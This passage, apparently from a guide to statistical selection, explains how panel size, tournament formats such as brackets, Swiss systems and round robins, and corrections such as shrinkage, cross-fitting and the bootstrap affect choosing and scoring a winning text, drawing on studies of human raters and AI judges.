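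The number of raters needed varies between contests. For the panel scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, the organiser needs 4 × *Ve*/*Vq* raters, which is 12 for the charity's paragraphs. With the variances that Leder and colleagues measured, 4 raters would be enough for the faces, but the abstract paintings would need 18. Average ratings can be reliable even when individuals agree little. Any two people agreed little about the paintings, but the average ratings had a reliability of 0.92 because about 47 people contributed to each.

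The organiser must also decide how to combine the raters' judgments. Stiennon and colleagues found that using the most common answer of three labelers, instead of one labeler's answer, raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on part of their data. Majority voting makes sense if the aim is to recover one particular verdict. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue against it when the judgments are subjective, because the disagreement is then part of what the evaluator wants to know. They recommend scoring against each rater separately and averaging the results.

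If 60% of readers prefer paragraph A to paragraph B, a majority of three random readers chooses A 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven does so 75% of the time. Larger panels pick the more popular paragraph more often, but this also means that how often A wins overstates its popularity by more. The share of individual votes for A is a better estimate of the share of readers who prefer it.

### Preferences that the whole pool shares

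If the raters all work in the charity's office, a double-rating study cannot tell true quality from pool bias, because both appear as agreement. Suppose that 0.10 of the quality variance of 0.25 is really a liking for accounts of how the charity is run, which the mailing list doesn't have. The expected leads of the winner are then:

| Office raters | Contest | Same people again | Fresh panel from the office | Mailing list |
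|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, one rating each | 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 3, two ratings each | 1.16 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 6, one rating each | 1.08 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 12, one rating each | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited number | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

With an unlimited number of office raters, the contest, the retest and the fresh panel all give a lead of 0.88, which is 0.35 too high. The larger panel makes a somewhat better choice for the mailing list, but the organiser has no warning of the remaining error because the three results match.

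*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) provides evidence that the rater pool matters. It analysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. For faces, people differed in how much weight they gave to features, but rarely in which features they liked. For art, they could have opposite preferences. In one sample, 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the average person when choosing between abstract and figurative works. When a different sample judged the same artworks, that group was much smaller.

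Such leanings matter even when the pool is fair. If 28% of the audience leans the opposite way, they would form a majority in about 19% of randomly chosen three-person panels and 3% of twelve-person panels. Such a majority would favour all the abstract works, so the contest could end with several similar candidates at the top, and the success of each would seem to confirm that of the others.

Matching the panel to the audience by age, gender, race and education may not be enough. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how individual people had rated texts for offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, safety and sentiment. Their data included about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people. With an identifier for each rater, the model learned those people's habits and predicted their ratings of new texts much better. For people it had not seen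 before, neither the identifier nor demographic details helped noticeably. Higashi likewise found that the preferences extracted for each person carried no information about self-reported demographics. There could still be pool bias between, say, office staff and donors, whose experience of the charity differs in ways that a demographic questionnaire would miss. These results suggest recruiting the panel from the mailing list itself rather than trying to match the list's demographics.

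Asking the office raters what other people would like is not a reliable remedy either. Leder and colleagues gave this instruction to half of their participants. The average answers had a correlation of 0.98 with other people's own ratings for faces, but only 0.64 for abstract paintings. Chance cannot explain much of that gap, since both sets of averages were highly reliable. When people had no common standard, they made shared errors about what others liked, which averaging more guesses would not have removed.

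### How well choices carry over to outsiders

OpenAI tested whether human preferences carry over to new raters while developing InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report the tests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors compared model outputs, and the researchers divided them into five groups. They trained a reward model on the comparisons of four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The model predicted the preferred output 72.4% of the time for labelers from its training groups and 69.6% of the time for those it had not learned from. (The paper's appendix prints the labels of the two figures the wrong way round.)

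Guessing would give 50%, so the reward model lost about an eighth of its advantage over guessing when the labelers were new. This small loss is weak evidence about panels of three, because four groups contain around 32 people, whose individual tastes largely average out during training. All of them had passed the same screening test, so the experiment could not detect a preference that the screening had selected for.

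In a separate test with a somewhat wider pool, Ouyang and colleagues hired new labelers from the same suppliers, without the screening test, and asked them to compare outputs from the finished models. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. The original labelers had preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time, and raters can agree on a quality difference that large even when their tastes differ considerably. Agreement is harder to get when they choose among sixteen similar paragraphs. Ouyang and colleagues describe their contractors as unrepresentative of the people the models affect, and call for more work on cases where people disagree about what a good answer is.

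The experiment in Köbis and Mossink's *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (2020) was closer to a panel contest. The researchers gave GPT-2, an early language model, the first two lines of poems by professional poets, and it wrote several continuations of each. The two researchers agreed on the best continuation and also drew one at random from the same outputs. Then 384 outside judges read ten pairs of poems, each with one by a human and one by the model, and picked the one they liked more. The model's poem won 37.7% of the comparisons when the researchers had chosen it and 33.1% when it had been drawn at random.

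The AI poems the researchers chose also did better with strangers than random ones, but by less than five percentage points. The selection had a larger effect on whether readers recognised the AI poems. A separate group of 185 people correctly identified the human poem in 65.5% of pairs with random AI poems, but in only 53.7% of pairs with chosen ones, which was not clearly better than guessing. The experiment measures how much the selection helped, but it can't measure how much the two researchers overestimated the winners, because they chose by consensus and gave no scores.

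The low win rates come from an old model. *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* (Hedrih, 2025) describes newer research in which readers could not tell AI poems from human ones and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Better models raise the quality of all the candidates but don't make readers' tastes more alike, and readers may disagree about exactly those differences that remain between good candidates.

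### When a particular person's taste is the aim

Sometimes the panel's taste is what the organiser wants. A designer with one client needs to please that client, and a student whose professor will mark an essay gains little from a random reader's opinion. Resnick and colleagues use a similar example, in which students grade coursework but a single professor's judgment is the standard. No other rater can replace the client or professor in these cases, so that person's taste counts as quality and only the noise is error.

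The advice about repeated ratings reverses when a client is choosing only for themselves. Suppose the client rates each of the same 16 paragraphs once, and the client's variances match those of the charity's raters. The measured lead is 1.77, of which 60%, or 1.06, reflects what the client will still like next week. Rating everything twice raises this lasting lead to 1.18. Three strangers would find the client a paragraph with a lead of only 0.62, and an unlimited number of strangers would raise that to 0.88, less than the client achieves alone by rating each paragraph once.

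A small sample of the client's ratings can still help if they have no time to rate every candidate. Higashi found that 10 to 20 judgments were enough to estimate a person's preferences and predict their ratings of things they had not seen. For artworks, 20 ratings improved the correlation between predicted and actual ratings by 0.09 over a model that treated everyone alike.

Whether an expert panel's own taste should count depends on why the panel was chosen. If the charity's three trustees must approve the paragraph, only their opinion counts, and the relevant lead is the 0.92 that would remain if they rated again. If the charity chose three fundraising experts to represent expert opinion in general, another three would be just as acceptable, and the lead to expect is 0.62. Neither figure measures what donors would think, because the experts may share preferences that donors lack.

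## Choosing the tournament format and dividing the votes

The charity's three raters can score the paragraphs one by one or vote between pairs, and the organiser can arrange those votes in several ways. The format determines how much the panel has to read, how likely the best paragraph is to win and how impressive a lucky winner looks.

### The formats step by step

In the format used so far, every rater scores every candidate, which takes *n* × *k* ratings for *n* candidates and *k* raters, or 48 for the charity. Scores show how much better one paragraph is than another, but only if raters make fine distinctions on the scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, an AI judge that scored answers separately gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When the same judge compared them directly, it called a tie in only 3.9% of pairs.

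A bracket removes one candidate per match, so *n* candidates take *n* − 1 matches. For the charity, that is 15 matches and 45 votes. Each vote requires reading two paragraphs, so the raters do 90 readings, compared with 48 in a scoring contest.

In double elimination, a candidate leaves after its second loss. First-time losers move to a second bracket, whose winner meets the unbeaten candidate in the final. If the unbeaten candidate loses, the two play once more. The 16 paragraphs need 30 or 31 matches, because 15 of them must lose twice and the champion may lose once.

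A Swiss tournament eliminates no candidates. Each round pairs candidates with the same record, so a paragraph with two wins meets another with two wins. With 16 paragraphs, four rounds of eight matches make 32 matches, 17 more than a bracket needs. After the fourth round exactly one paragraph is unbeaten, and like a bracket champion, it has beaten another unbeaten paragraph in every round. If the organiser simply picks that paragraph, the 17 extra matches only sort the others.

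A round robin compares every pair, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 matches. The organiser can count each candidate's wins, or fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each candidate a positive strength *q*. Laureti, Mathiesen and Zhang, in *Selection by pairwise comparisons with limited resources*, credit the model to Zermelo and state it as

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{q_i}{q_i+q_j}$$

A paragraph of strength 7 should therefore get 70% of the votes against one of strength 3. To fit the model, the organiser writes each strength as $q_i = e^{\beta_i}$ and looks for the values of β that make the observed votes most probable. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the quantity to maximise:

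$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} W_{ij}\,\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_j-\beta_i}}$$

Here *W*ᵢⱼ is the number of votes that candidate *i* received against candidate *j*. In a complete round robin, all candidates face the same opponents, so the fit ranks them in the same order as their total votes. The fit is more useful after a Swiss tournament, where some candidates had harder opponents than others. A candidate that won every vote has no finite estimate, but adding half a vote to each side of every match makes the estimate finite.

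| Format | Matches for *n* candidates | Matches for 16 | Judgments from three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | none | none | 48 scores |
| Bracket | *n* − 1 | 15 | 45 votes |
| Double elimination | 2*n* − 2 or 2*n* − 1 | 30 or 31 | 90 or 93 votes |
| Swiss, log₂ *n* rounds | (*n*/2) log₂ *n* | 32 | 96 votes |
| Round robin | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 120 | 360 votes |

Votes have one clear advantage over scores: a rater's severity affects both paragraphs in a pair equally, so different people can judge different matches.

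### What a bracket record is worth

Even when all 16 paragraphs are identical, as in the earlier example, the champion wins all four matches with an average of 75% of the votes. That share falls slowly as more people vote on each match. The table assumes that all votes are independent.

| Votes per match | Total votes | Champion's average share if all 16 are identical | Chance that the best paragraph wins, at 70% per vote |
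|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 100% | 24% |
| 3 | 45 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 75 | 69% | 49% |
| 9 | 135 | 64% | 66% |

An ordinary significance test gives the wrong answer here because it assumes the champion was chosen before the voting. With three votes per match, the champion's four matches produce 12 votes. A paragraph chosen in advance that is no better than the rest would get 10 or more of those votes only 2% of the time. When all 16 paragraphs are identical, the champion gets 10 or more in 26% of brackets. Winning four matches guarantees it at least eight votes, so it reaches 10 if two of the wins are unanimous.

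The last column of the table is calculated by assuming that one paragraph is the best and wins any single vote with probability 0.7. With three raters per match, it wins a match 78% of the time and four in a row 38% of the time (0.784⁴), so the bracket usually selects a different paragraph. A probability of 0.7 is realistic for the charity's example. If people vote for the paragraph they would have scored higher, the best of the 16 gets about 76% of the votes against a randomly drawn rival, but only about 58% against the second best.

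Under the same assumptions, double elimination with three votes per match raises the best paragraph's chance of winning from 38% to 51%, using at least 90 votes. An ordinary bracket reaches 49% with five votes per match (75 votes) and 58% with seven (105 votes). Double elimination therefore works about as well as an ordinary bracket with the same total number of votes.

A full round robin with three raters finds the best paragraph roughly 85% of the time, using 360 votes. A bracket with 23 votes per match uses 345 and succeeds more than 90% of the time. Laureti and colleagues explain that round robins are inefficient because they treat all comparisons as equally useful, although many are between candidates that have no chance of winning.

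### When the same panel judges every round

These chances are too optimistic if the same three people judge every match, because their tastes carry over from one match to the next. A paragraph that wins the first round because one rater loves dogs has the same advantage in the final.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a single reader whose opinions never change. Suppose one of 16 paragraphs is the best, the other 15 are equally good, and a random reader would choose the best over any one of them with probability 0.7. If a different reader judged each match, the best paragraph would win the bracket 24% of the time. If one reader judged them all, it would win only if it were that reader's favourite of the 16, which happens 19% of the time. The late rounds are harder with one reader because the surviving opponents are the ones that reader overrates, and a new reader would probably not overrate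 them too.

If a panel's opinions were completely fixed and the higher average score decided each match, the bracket's champion would always be the paragraph with the highest average score. Its four wins would add no evidence beyond those averages, and the organiser could have found it with 48 scores. A round robin would add nothing either, because each rater could supply all 120 votes by ranking the 16 paragraphs once. The charity's raters have only partly fixed opinions. Taste accounts for 0.35 of their total error variance of 0.75, so nearly half of that variance carries over from one round to the next.

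The remedy is to use different readers for each match. Forty-five readers with one vote each cast the same number of votes as three readers with 15 each, but the later rounds then provide new evidence. The readers should still come from the charity's mailing list.

Experiments with AI judges show that repeated votes from the same source can add little. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, each bracket contained eight solutions to a problem. Taking five votes per match from a judge on which solution was better overall, instead of one, raised the share of correct final choices by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points. Replacing those five votes with votes on separate aspects, such as logical soundness and domain knowledge, raised it by a further 2 to 13 points. Some of that gain may come from the more specific instructions, but the judge's repeated answers evidently shared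 many errors.

An organiser could assign separate aspects to human raters too, but the choice of aspects would then influence which candidate wins. When the same researchers added a vote for conciseness and gave it triple weight, the selected mathematical solutions became 8% to 16% shorter.

### Seeding and cyclic preferences

In a random draw, the two best paragraphs land in the same half of the bracket 47% of the time and then cannot both reach the final. Seeding prevents this by using a preliminary ranking to keep the strongest paragraphs apart. It matters most when the organiser needs the whole ranking. If only the winner counts, seeding matters less because the best paragraph will usually have to beat a strong rival at some point anyway.

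*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments* needed only a champion. When it repeated its brackets with five random draws, accuracy differed by 1 to 4.3 points between the worst draw and the best. But many of its problems had several correct solutions, so an unlucky draw for one of them did little harm. An unlucky draw can do more harm in a contest with a single outstanding candidate.

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used rankings of eight outputs to train a model to plan trips, so they needed the full order. They compared each output with a reference output to get the seeds, then ran a bracket, using 14 comparisons in total. The trained model beat a baseline 32.5% of the time, almost as often as a model trained on full round robins of 28 comparisons (32.9%). Double elimination with a random draw also took about 14 comparisons and gave 30.2%, and a Swiss tournament gave 28.3%. These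 percentages measure how useful the rankings were for training, not how good each group's first-placed output was.

If the seeds come from the panel's own earlier scores, its favourite gets the easiest opponents, so the panel's taste helps that output in both the seeding and the voting. Seeds from a separate group of readers, or even from a rough automatic score, are better.

Sometimes a panel has no overall favourite. Suppose one rater ranks three paragraphs A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet the panel prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. In a bracket, the paragraph that sits out the first match wins. A round robin reveals the cycle, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same strength, which reasonably treats them as tied. Such a cycle appears about 6% of the time if three raters rank three equally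 good paragraphs at random, and 25% of the time if each match is decided by a coin toss.

Xu and colleagues measured how often AI judges' preferences formed cycles when the judges compared answers from three language models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 4% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in ability, and on 8.5% when they were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21% to 23%, close to the rate expected from coin tosses. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. A panel contest has no such averaging, because each candidate is a single text. The candidates left in the late rounds also tend to be similar.

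Xu and colleagues then checked the judge's rankings against human votes on Chatbot Arena. A round robin with a Bradley-Terry fit gave a rank correlation of 0.964, compared with 0.950 when every model faced the same fixed opponent. They also placed each new model by matching it with opponents close to its estimated strength, which took 5 comparisons instead of 19 on a leaderboard of 20 and gave nearly the same result.

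### Format comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The judges in the recent format comparisons are language models, so the results are only indirect evidence about people. A model can compare 28 pairs of long solutions without getting tired, and it has no access to its earlier answers unless someone supplies them.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments* tested several formats on the same chess problems, with eight candidate answers each. A random answer was correct 57.3% of the time, and at least one of the eight was correct in 80% of problems. Single elimination picked a correct answer in 70% of problems, a Swiss tournament in 70.3%, double elimination in 72.3%, and a round robin in 75.7%. The paper concludes that single elimination captures most of the available information. It achieved 56% of the possible improvement over a random choice with 7 matches, while the round robin achieved 81% with 28.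 Single elimination and the Swiss tournament would be expected to perform similarly, since both choose an unbeaten candidate after three rounds. On another chess task, where answers varied in quality rather than being simply right or wrong, the ranking of the formats changed with the model that wrote the answers.

A Swiss tournament makes better use of its extra matches when the goal is to rank the whole field. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks language models by how well they conduct therapeutic conversations, reports that the ranking after four Swiss rounds agreed closely with that of a full round robin and that the Swiss format was about twice as efficient.

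*BracketRank* (2026), which ranks documents by relevance by having groups of them compete, found that a round robin was worse than a bracket. Single elimination gave the best ranking overall, double elimination was the best at putting a relevant document first, and the round robin was clearly worse in the top ten. The paper attributes this to noise from the many extra comparisons. But independent comparisons should improve a ranking if the system combines them well, so the result probably has more to do with how this system turned comparisons into a ranking, or with errors that the judge repeated.

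Which format works best can also depend on the set of candidates. In *Joint Consistency*, Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026) selected answers to competition mathematics problems from large collections of models' solutions. On the AIME 2025 problems, with half of the full collection, a knockout chose correctly 96% of the time, compared with 90% for a Bradley-Terry fit. With solutions from weaker models only, the knockout averaged 46% and Bradley-Terry 55%. This may be because many solutions share the same final answer. A common answer stays in a knockout as long as any copy of it does, which helps if the answer is right and hurts if it is wrong. Elo ratings, which change after every comparison and so depend on the order of the matches, were the least accurate in the weak collections and usually among the least accurate in the full ones.

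It is also unclear whether comparing candidates works better than scoring them separately. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, direct comparison was much better for choosing between two answers. It achieved 61.2% of the improvement that a perfect choice would make over a random one, while separate scores achieved 21.1%. With four answers, scoring did better than a full round robin. Scoring achieved 26.2% and the round robin 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini, a small judge, and the figures for GPT-5 were 79.8% and 68.6%. The four-answer tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

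Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, compared model judges' grades with human grades. The judges scored both answers in each match of a knockout tournament, and each answer's final grade was its average score over all its matches. On average, this raised the correlation with human grades from 0.405 to 0.475. The gain was consistent for university exam answers. For translations, however, the largest judge agreed better with people when it scored each translation alone (0.397) than in the knockout (0.268). Grades for translations that survived the first round also matched human grades less closely. The researchers suspect that the extra comparisons introduced noise, but survivors also tend to be more alike, which by itself lowers a correlation.

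### Dividing 48 ratings

Suppose the charity can afford 48 ratings and a model can write any number of paragraphs at almost no cost. The organiser has to decide how many paragraphs to divide the ratings among. The inflation formula gives the expected result of each division, using the same variances as before (0.25 for quality and 0.75 for error) and a scale on which the average paragraph scores 50.

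| Candidates | Raters | True lead | Inflation | Winning score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.67 | 95 | 61 |
| 24 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 81 | 62 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 75 | 62 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 72 | 62 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 67 | 62 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 62 | 59 |

With 48 votes to divide, assigning three raters to each of 16 paragraphs gives the highest true lead, though anything from 12 to 24 paragraphs does almost as well. Assigning twelve raters to each of four paragraphs gives the most accurate scores, but the best of four is usually not very good. A single rater judging 48 paragraphs has much better material to choose from but often fails to recognise it.

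Because the true lead changes little near the optimum, an organiser who also cares about the score can reduce the inflation with little loss. Moving from 16 paragraphs to 8 lowers the true lead by 0.04, less than one point on the charity's scale, and cuts the inflation by more than half. However, all of these divisions use every rating to choose the winner and leave none for checking it with a fresh panel.

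The best division depends on how hard the candidates are to tell apart. If quality and error had equal variances, as they did for the men's faces that Leder and colleagues studied, one or two raters per candidate would be enough. For the near-copies discussed earlier, with a quality variance of only 0.0625 and the same error, 48 ratings are best divided among about eight candidates, with six raters each. When more ratings are available, both the number of candidates and the number of raters per candidate should increase. With 480 ratings and the charity's original variances, about 80 candidates and six raters each give the winner a true lead of 0.99, about 60% more than with 48 ratings.

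### Giving more ratings to the leaders

Equal division wastes ratings on paragraphs that are clearly out of the running after the first reader. Successive halving avoids this by rating everything briefly, dropping the lower half and spending the next ratings on the rest. The charity could proceed as follows:

1. One person scores all 16 paragraphs, and the organiser keeps the best eight.
2. Two other people score those eight, and the organiser keeps the four with the highest averages so far.
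3. Four more people score the last four, and the highest average over all seven raters wins.

Each step takes 16 ratings, so the total is again 48, but the finalists have seven ratings each instead of three. A rough calculation puts the winner's true lead at about 0.70, compared with 0.62 for equal division. The lead could not exceed 0.74, the value for rating all 16 paragraphs seven times, which would require 112 ratings. The main risk is in the first step, where a single reader drops the truly best paragraph about one time in six. The loss is usually small because other good paragraphs remain.

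The seven raters have to be different people, so that their tastes average out as well.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* simulated a similar scheme for an AI judge choosing among four answers. The judge scored each answer once. If the leader was not clearly ahead, it scored the top two again, up to three times. It picked the best answer 51.0% of the time with an average of 7.7 scores per prompt. Scoring every answer once gave 48.4% with 4 scores, and scoring every answer five times gave 51.4% with 20. The adaptive scheme therefore achieved most of the improvement with about a quarter of the extra scores, although the improvement was small.

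A rule that stops the contest once the leader is far enough ahead tends to stop it when chance has inflated the lead, so the final margin overstates the real one.

Pairwise votes can be adaptive too. Laureti and colleagues tested a method that always chooses the comparison expected to reveal most about which candidate is best. In a difficult test case, where one candidate had a small advantage and all the others were equal, the number of comparisons needed grew in proportion to the number of candidates, more slowly than with repeated round robins. The method requires knowing in advance how likely the best candidate is to win a comparison. A simpler method without this requirement pairs candidates at random, replaces each loser with a copy of the winner, and occasionally brings back a candidate that had dropped out. It was less efficient than the first method but still clearly better than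 round robins.

### When many small tests are better

Internet companies face a related problem when they divide their users among experiments. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, showed that a company should run a few large, precise tests if most of its gains come from typical ideas. If most come from rare, very large successes, it should try many more ideas, possibly with a smaller test of each. A distribution has fat tails when such extremes are fairly common.

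The reason is that a small test cannot detect a small improvement but easily detects a huge one. When huge improvements account for most of the total value, measuring the rest precisely adds little. In an earlier version, *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) examined about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing and found very fat tails. They concluded that Bing's tests, which averaged about 20 million users each, were larger than necessary.

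In a panel contest, the charity keeps only one paragraph, whereas a company can adopt every idea that works. The charity also has to send something, so even one rating per paragraph improves its choice. A small test has little value to a company if it is unlikely to change the decision to reject an idea. These differences are why the best division of 48 ratings included a fair number of candidates even though quality was normally distributed.

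The case for more candidates is even stronger when the distribution of quality has fat tails. Suppose that one paragraph in 16, on average, is exceptional and 2.07 units better than the rest, which are all equally good. The quality variance is still about 0.25, but the best division changes. With 48 paragraphs and one rater, an exceptional paragraph wins almost 80% of the time. This falls to about 75% with 24 paragraphs and two raters, 63% with 16 and three, 40% with eight and six, and 23% with four and twelve. In the small contests, an exceptional paragraph almost always wins if there is one, but most of the time there isn't one among the candidates.

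An organiser can look for this pattern in earlier contests by checking how past winners score with fresh raters. If the winners are usually only slightly ahead of the other candidates, quality probably has thin tails, and more raters per candidate would probably help. If a few winners are still far ahead, the next contest should test more candidates. The original panel's scores are a poor guide because, with one or two raters per candidate, an ordinary paragraph can look exceptional by luck.

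## Estimating the winner's real quality after the contest

The charity's winning paragraph scored 75, and the inflation formula puts its true quality at about 62. But that figure is an average over many contests, and it depends on variances that the organiser assumed beforehand. To learn more about this particular winner, the organiser can collect new ratings or make better use of the old ones.

### Three questions about the winner

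Berman and colleagues separate three questions: how good the chosen option is, how its score compares with the quality of the truly best option, and how much the organiser lost by choosing it. In the charity's contest, the best and the chosen paragraph have these expected true leads over the average paragraph:

$$\text{best} = \kappa(n)\sqrt{V_q} = 0.88 \qquad\qquad \text{chosen} = \kappa(n)\sqrt{r\,V_q} = 0.62$$

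The expected loss is the difference, 0.26. The winner's measured lead of 1.25 therefore overestimates the chosen paragraph's real lead by 0.62, but the best paragraph's by only 0.37.

The chosen paragraph's quality matters for announcing a score or replacing the current email, but the best paragraph's quality matters more if the charity will keep testing the same 16 and will probably find the best one eventually. The loss, which is the difference between the two, is the most that further testing of these 16 paragraphs could gain. On average it is only 0.26, or about five points.

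A correction that reduces bias in the winner's estimated quality can make it harder to choose between options. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, splitting the data gave almost unbiased estimates of the chosen option but led to worse choices, because fewer observations were left for choosing. Corrections also often make estimates less precise. When a new version competes with a well-tested old one, the corrected estimate may be so uncertain that the organiser can no longer tell whether switching is worthwhile.

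### A fresh panel

The most dependable way to find out how good the winner is, is to ask people who took no part in the contest. Each of *m* new raters scores the winner and a reference text, such as the charity's current email, in random order and without knowing which is which. The organiser subtracts each person's reference score from their score for the winner and averages the differences. Severity cancels out, and the remaining standard error is

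$$\sqrt{\frac{2V_e}{m}}$$

With *Ve* = 0.75, the standard error is 0.5 with six fresh raters, or ten points on the charity's scale, and 0.25 with 24, or five points. If the winner is really 0.62 better than the reference, six raters would find a statistically significant difference at most a quarter of the time, and 24 would find one about 70% of the time. Scoring both outputs, 24 raters would give 48 ratings, as many as the whole contest used.

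When raters are scarce but have time, each can score several reference texts. If six raters each score the winner and three reference texts, the standard error of the winner's lead over the average of the three is 0.41. If twelve raters each score the winner and one reference text, the total is still 24 ratings but the standard error is 0.35, so adding raters helps more than adding reference texts.

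The new raters should come from the mailing list, to avoid pool bias, and the organiser has to accept the score from the first new panel. If the organiser recruited another panel after a disappointing score and reported the better of the two, that choice would inflate the estimate again.

### Splitting the original raters

The organiser can also keep some of the original raters out of the choice. Two of the charity's three raters could pick the winner, and the third could supply the estimate. This needs no extra ratings, but it makes the choice worse. The expected true lead falls from 0.62 to 0.56 if two raters choose, and to 0.44 if only one does. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, measured the same kind of loss in simulations of a job-training trial at 13 sites. Using only half of the data to choose the best site lowered the chosen site's true effect on earnings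 by $514, or more than 26%.

Cross-fitting avoids this loss by letting all three raters choose the actual winner and using the split only for the estimate. The organiser leaves out each rater in turn, finds the paragraph that the other two scored highest, and notes how far the left-out rater placed it above that rater's own average. The estimate is the mean of the three results:

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(y_{i,\,w(-i)}-\bar y_i\right)$$

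Here *w*(−*i*) is the choice of the two raters other than *i*. The expected result is 0.56, slightly below the winner's expected true lead of 0.62, because two raters make each choice instead of three. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) found the same small downward bias in a method they used at Netflix, described in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*. They reduce it by leaving out smaller portions of the data, which isn't possible with a panel of three.

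The larger problem is that the estimate is imprecise. It uses only three ratings, so its standard error is at least 0.5. The true figure is somewhat higher because each rater helps choose the paragraphs that the others check, which makes their errors correlated. Berman and colleagues found that confidence intervals from cross-fitting can be too narrow in small samples for this reason. The three pairs of raters may also pick three different paragraphs. If they do, the result measures how well this kind of contest works, not the quality of any one paragraph.

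### Shrinkage

Shrinkage multiplies the winner's measured lead by the reliability of the panel scores. With a reliability of 0.5, the charity's lead of 1.25 becomes 0.62. If quality is normally distributed and the organiser knows the reliability, the winner's true lead varies around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.35. Shrinkage is then as precise as a new panel of twelve raters, and it needs no new ratings.

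The trouble is that the organiser usually has to estimate the reliability from the same contest, as

$$\hat r = 1-\frac{\hat V_e/k}{S^2}$$

Sixteen candidates and three raters are too few to estimate reliability well. When the true reliability is 0.5, nine contests out of ten give an estimate between −0.12 and 0.75. If the organiser treats negative estimates as zero, a winner that leads by 1.25 could have a corrected lead of anything from 0 to 0.94. Combining twenty similar contests, if the organiser could do so, would reduce the standard error of the estimate from about 0.22 to 0.05.

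Once the organiser has a good value for the reliability, the shrunken contest lead combines well with ratings from a fresh panel. If the reference text is as good as the average paragraph, weighting each source by its precision gives the shrunken lead a weight of two thirds and six fresh raters one third, and reduces the uncertainty to 0.29. With 24 fresh raters, the weights are reversed and the uncertainty is 0.20. Averaging the unshrunken contest score with the new ratings would bring back part of the inflation.

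Multiplying every lead by the same number is right only if quality is normally distributed. Tweedie's formula, which Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, traces to a 1956 paper by Robbins, drops that assumption and requires only that the errors be normal. If *f* is the distribution of panel scores across candidates, a candidate with score *x* has an expected quality of

$$x+\frac{V_e}{k}\,\frac{d}{dx}\ln f(x)$$

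The second term depends on how steeply the distribution falls at *x*. Near the top, scores just below *x* are more common than scores just above it, so a candidate at *x* is more likely to have risen there by luck than to have fallen there from above. For normal scores with a variance of 0.5, the slope at 1.25 is −2.5. Multiplying it by the error variance of 0.25 gives a correction of −0.62, the same as ordinary shrinkage. A fat-tailed distribution falls less steeply far from the centre, so an outstanding score needs less correction.

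Efron's method is meant for a large number of estimates. A contest with 16 candidates usually has only one or two scores near the top, so the organiser cannot measure the slope there. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, solve this problem for experiments at Meta by assuming a shape for the tails. Their method assumes a larger variance of quality for a candidate with a larger lead:

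$$v=\frac{\text{lead}^2+V_q}{4} \qquad\qquad \text{corrected lead}=\frac{v}{v+V_e/k}\times\text{lead}$$

This reduces the charity's lead from 1.25 to 0.81. It reduces a lead of 2.5 to 2.17, whereas ordinary shrinkage would reduce it to 1.25. The two methods therefore differ most for exceptional winners. If quality is normally distributed, the estimate of 0.81 is about 0.18 too high.

### The bootstrap

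The bootstrap imitates the contest on a computer. The organiser draws three raters at random from the original three, allowing repeats, averages their scores and finds the winner of this imitation contest. The inflation in the imitation is the winner's new score minus the score that the same paragraph had in the real contest. The organiser repeats this a few hundred times, averages the differences and subtracts the result from the real winner's score. If *M* is that score, *M*ᵇ is the winning score in imitation *b*, and *s*ᵇ is the same paragraph's score in the real contest, then

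$$\text{corrected score}=M-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(M^{b}-s^{b}\right)$$

For the charity, this would subtract only 0.34 on average, little more than half of the inflation. The imitation treats the original panel scores as true qualities, but luck has already doubled their variance, so near-ties look rarer than they are. Three raters drawn from the same three people also vary less between draws than three new raters would.

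The ordinary bootstrap fails when the leading options are tied. Berman and colleagues tested several fixes, such as drawing smaller samples, and found that the results depended heavily on the settings. When the samples were too small, the correction was too large.

### Using the runner-up's score

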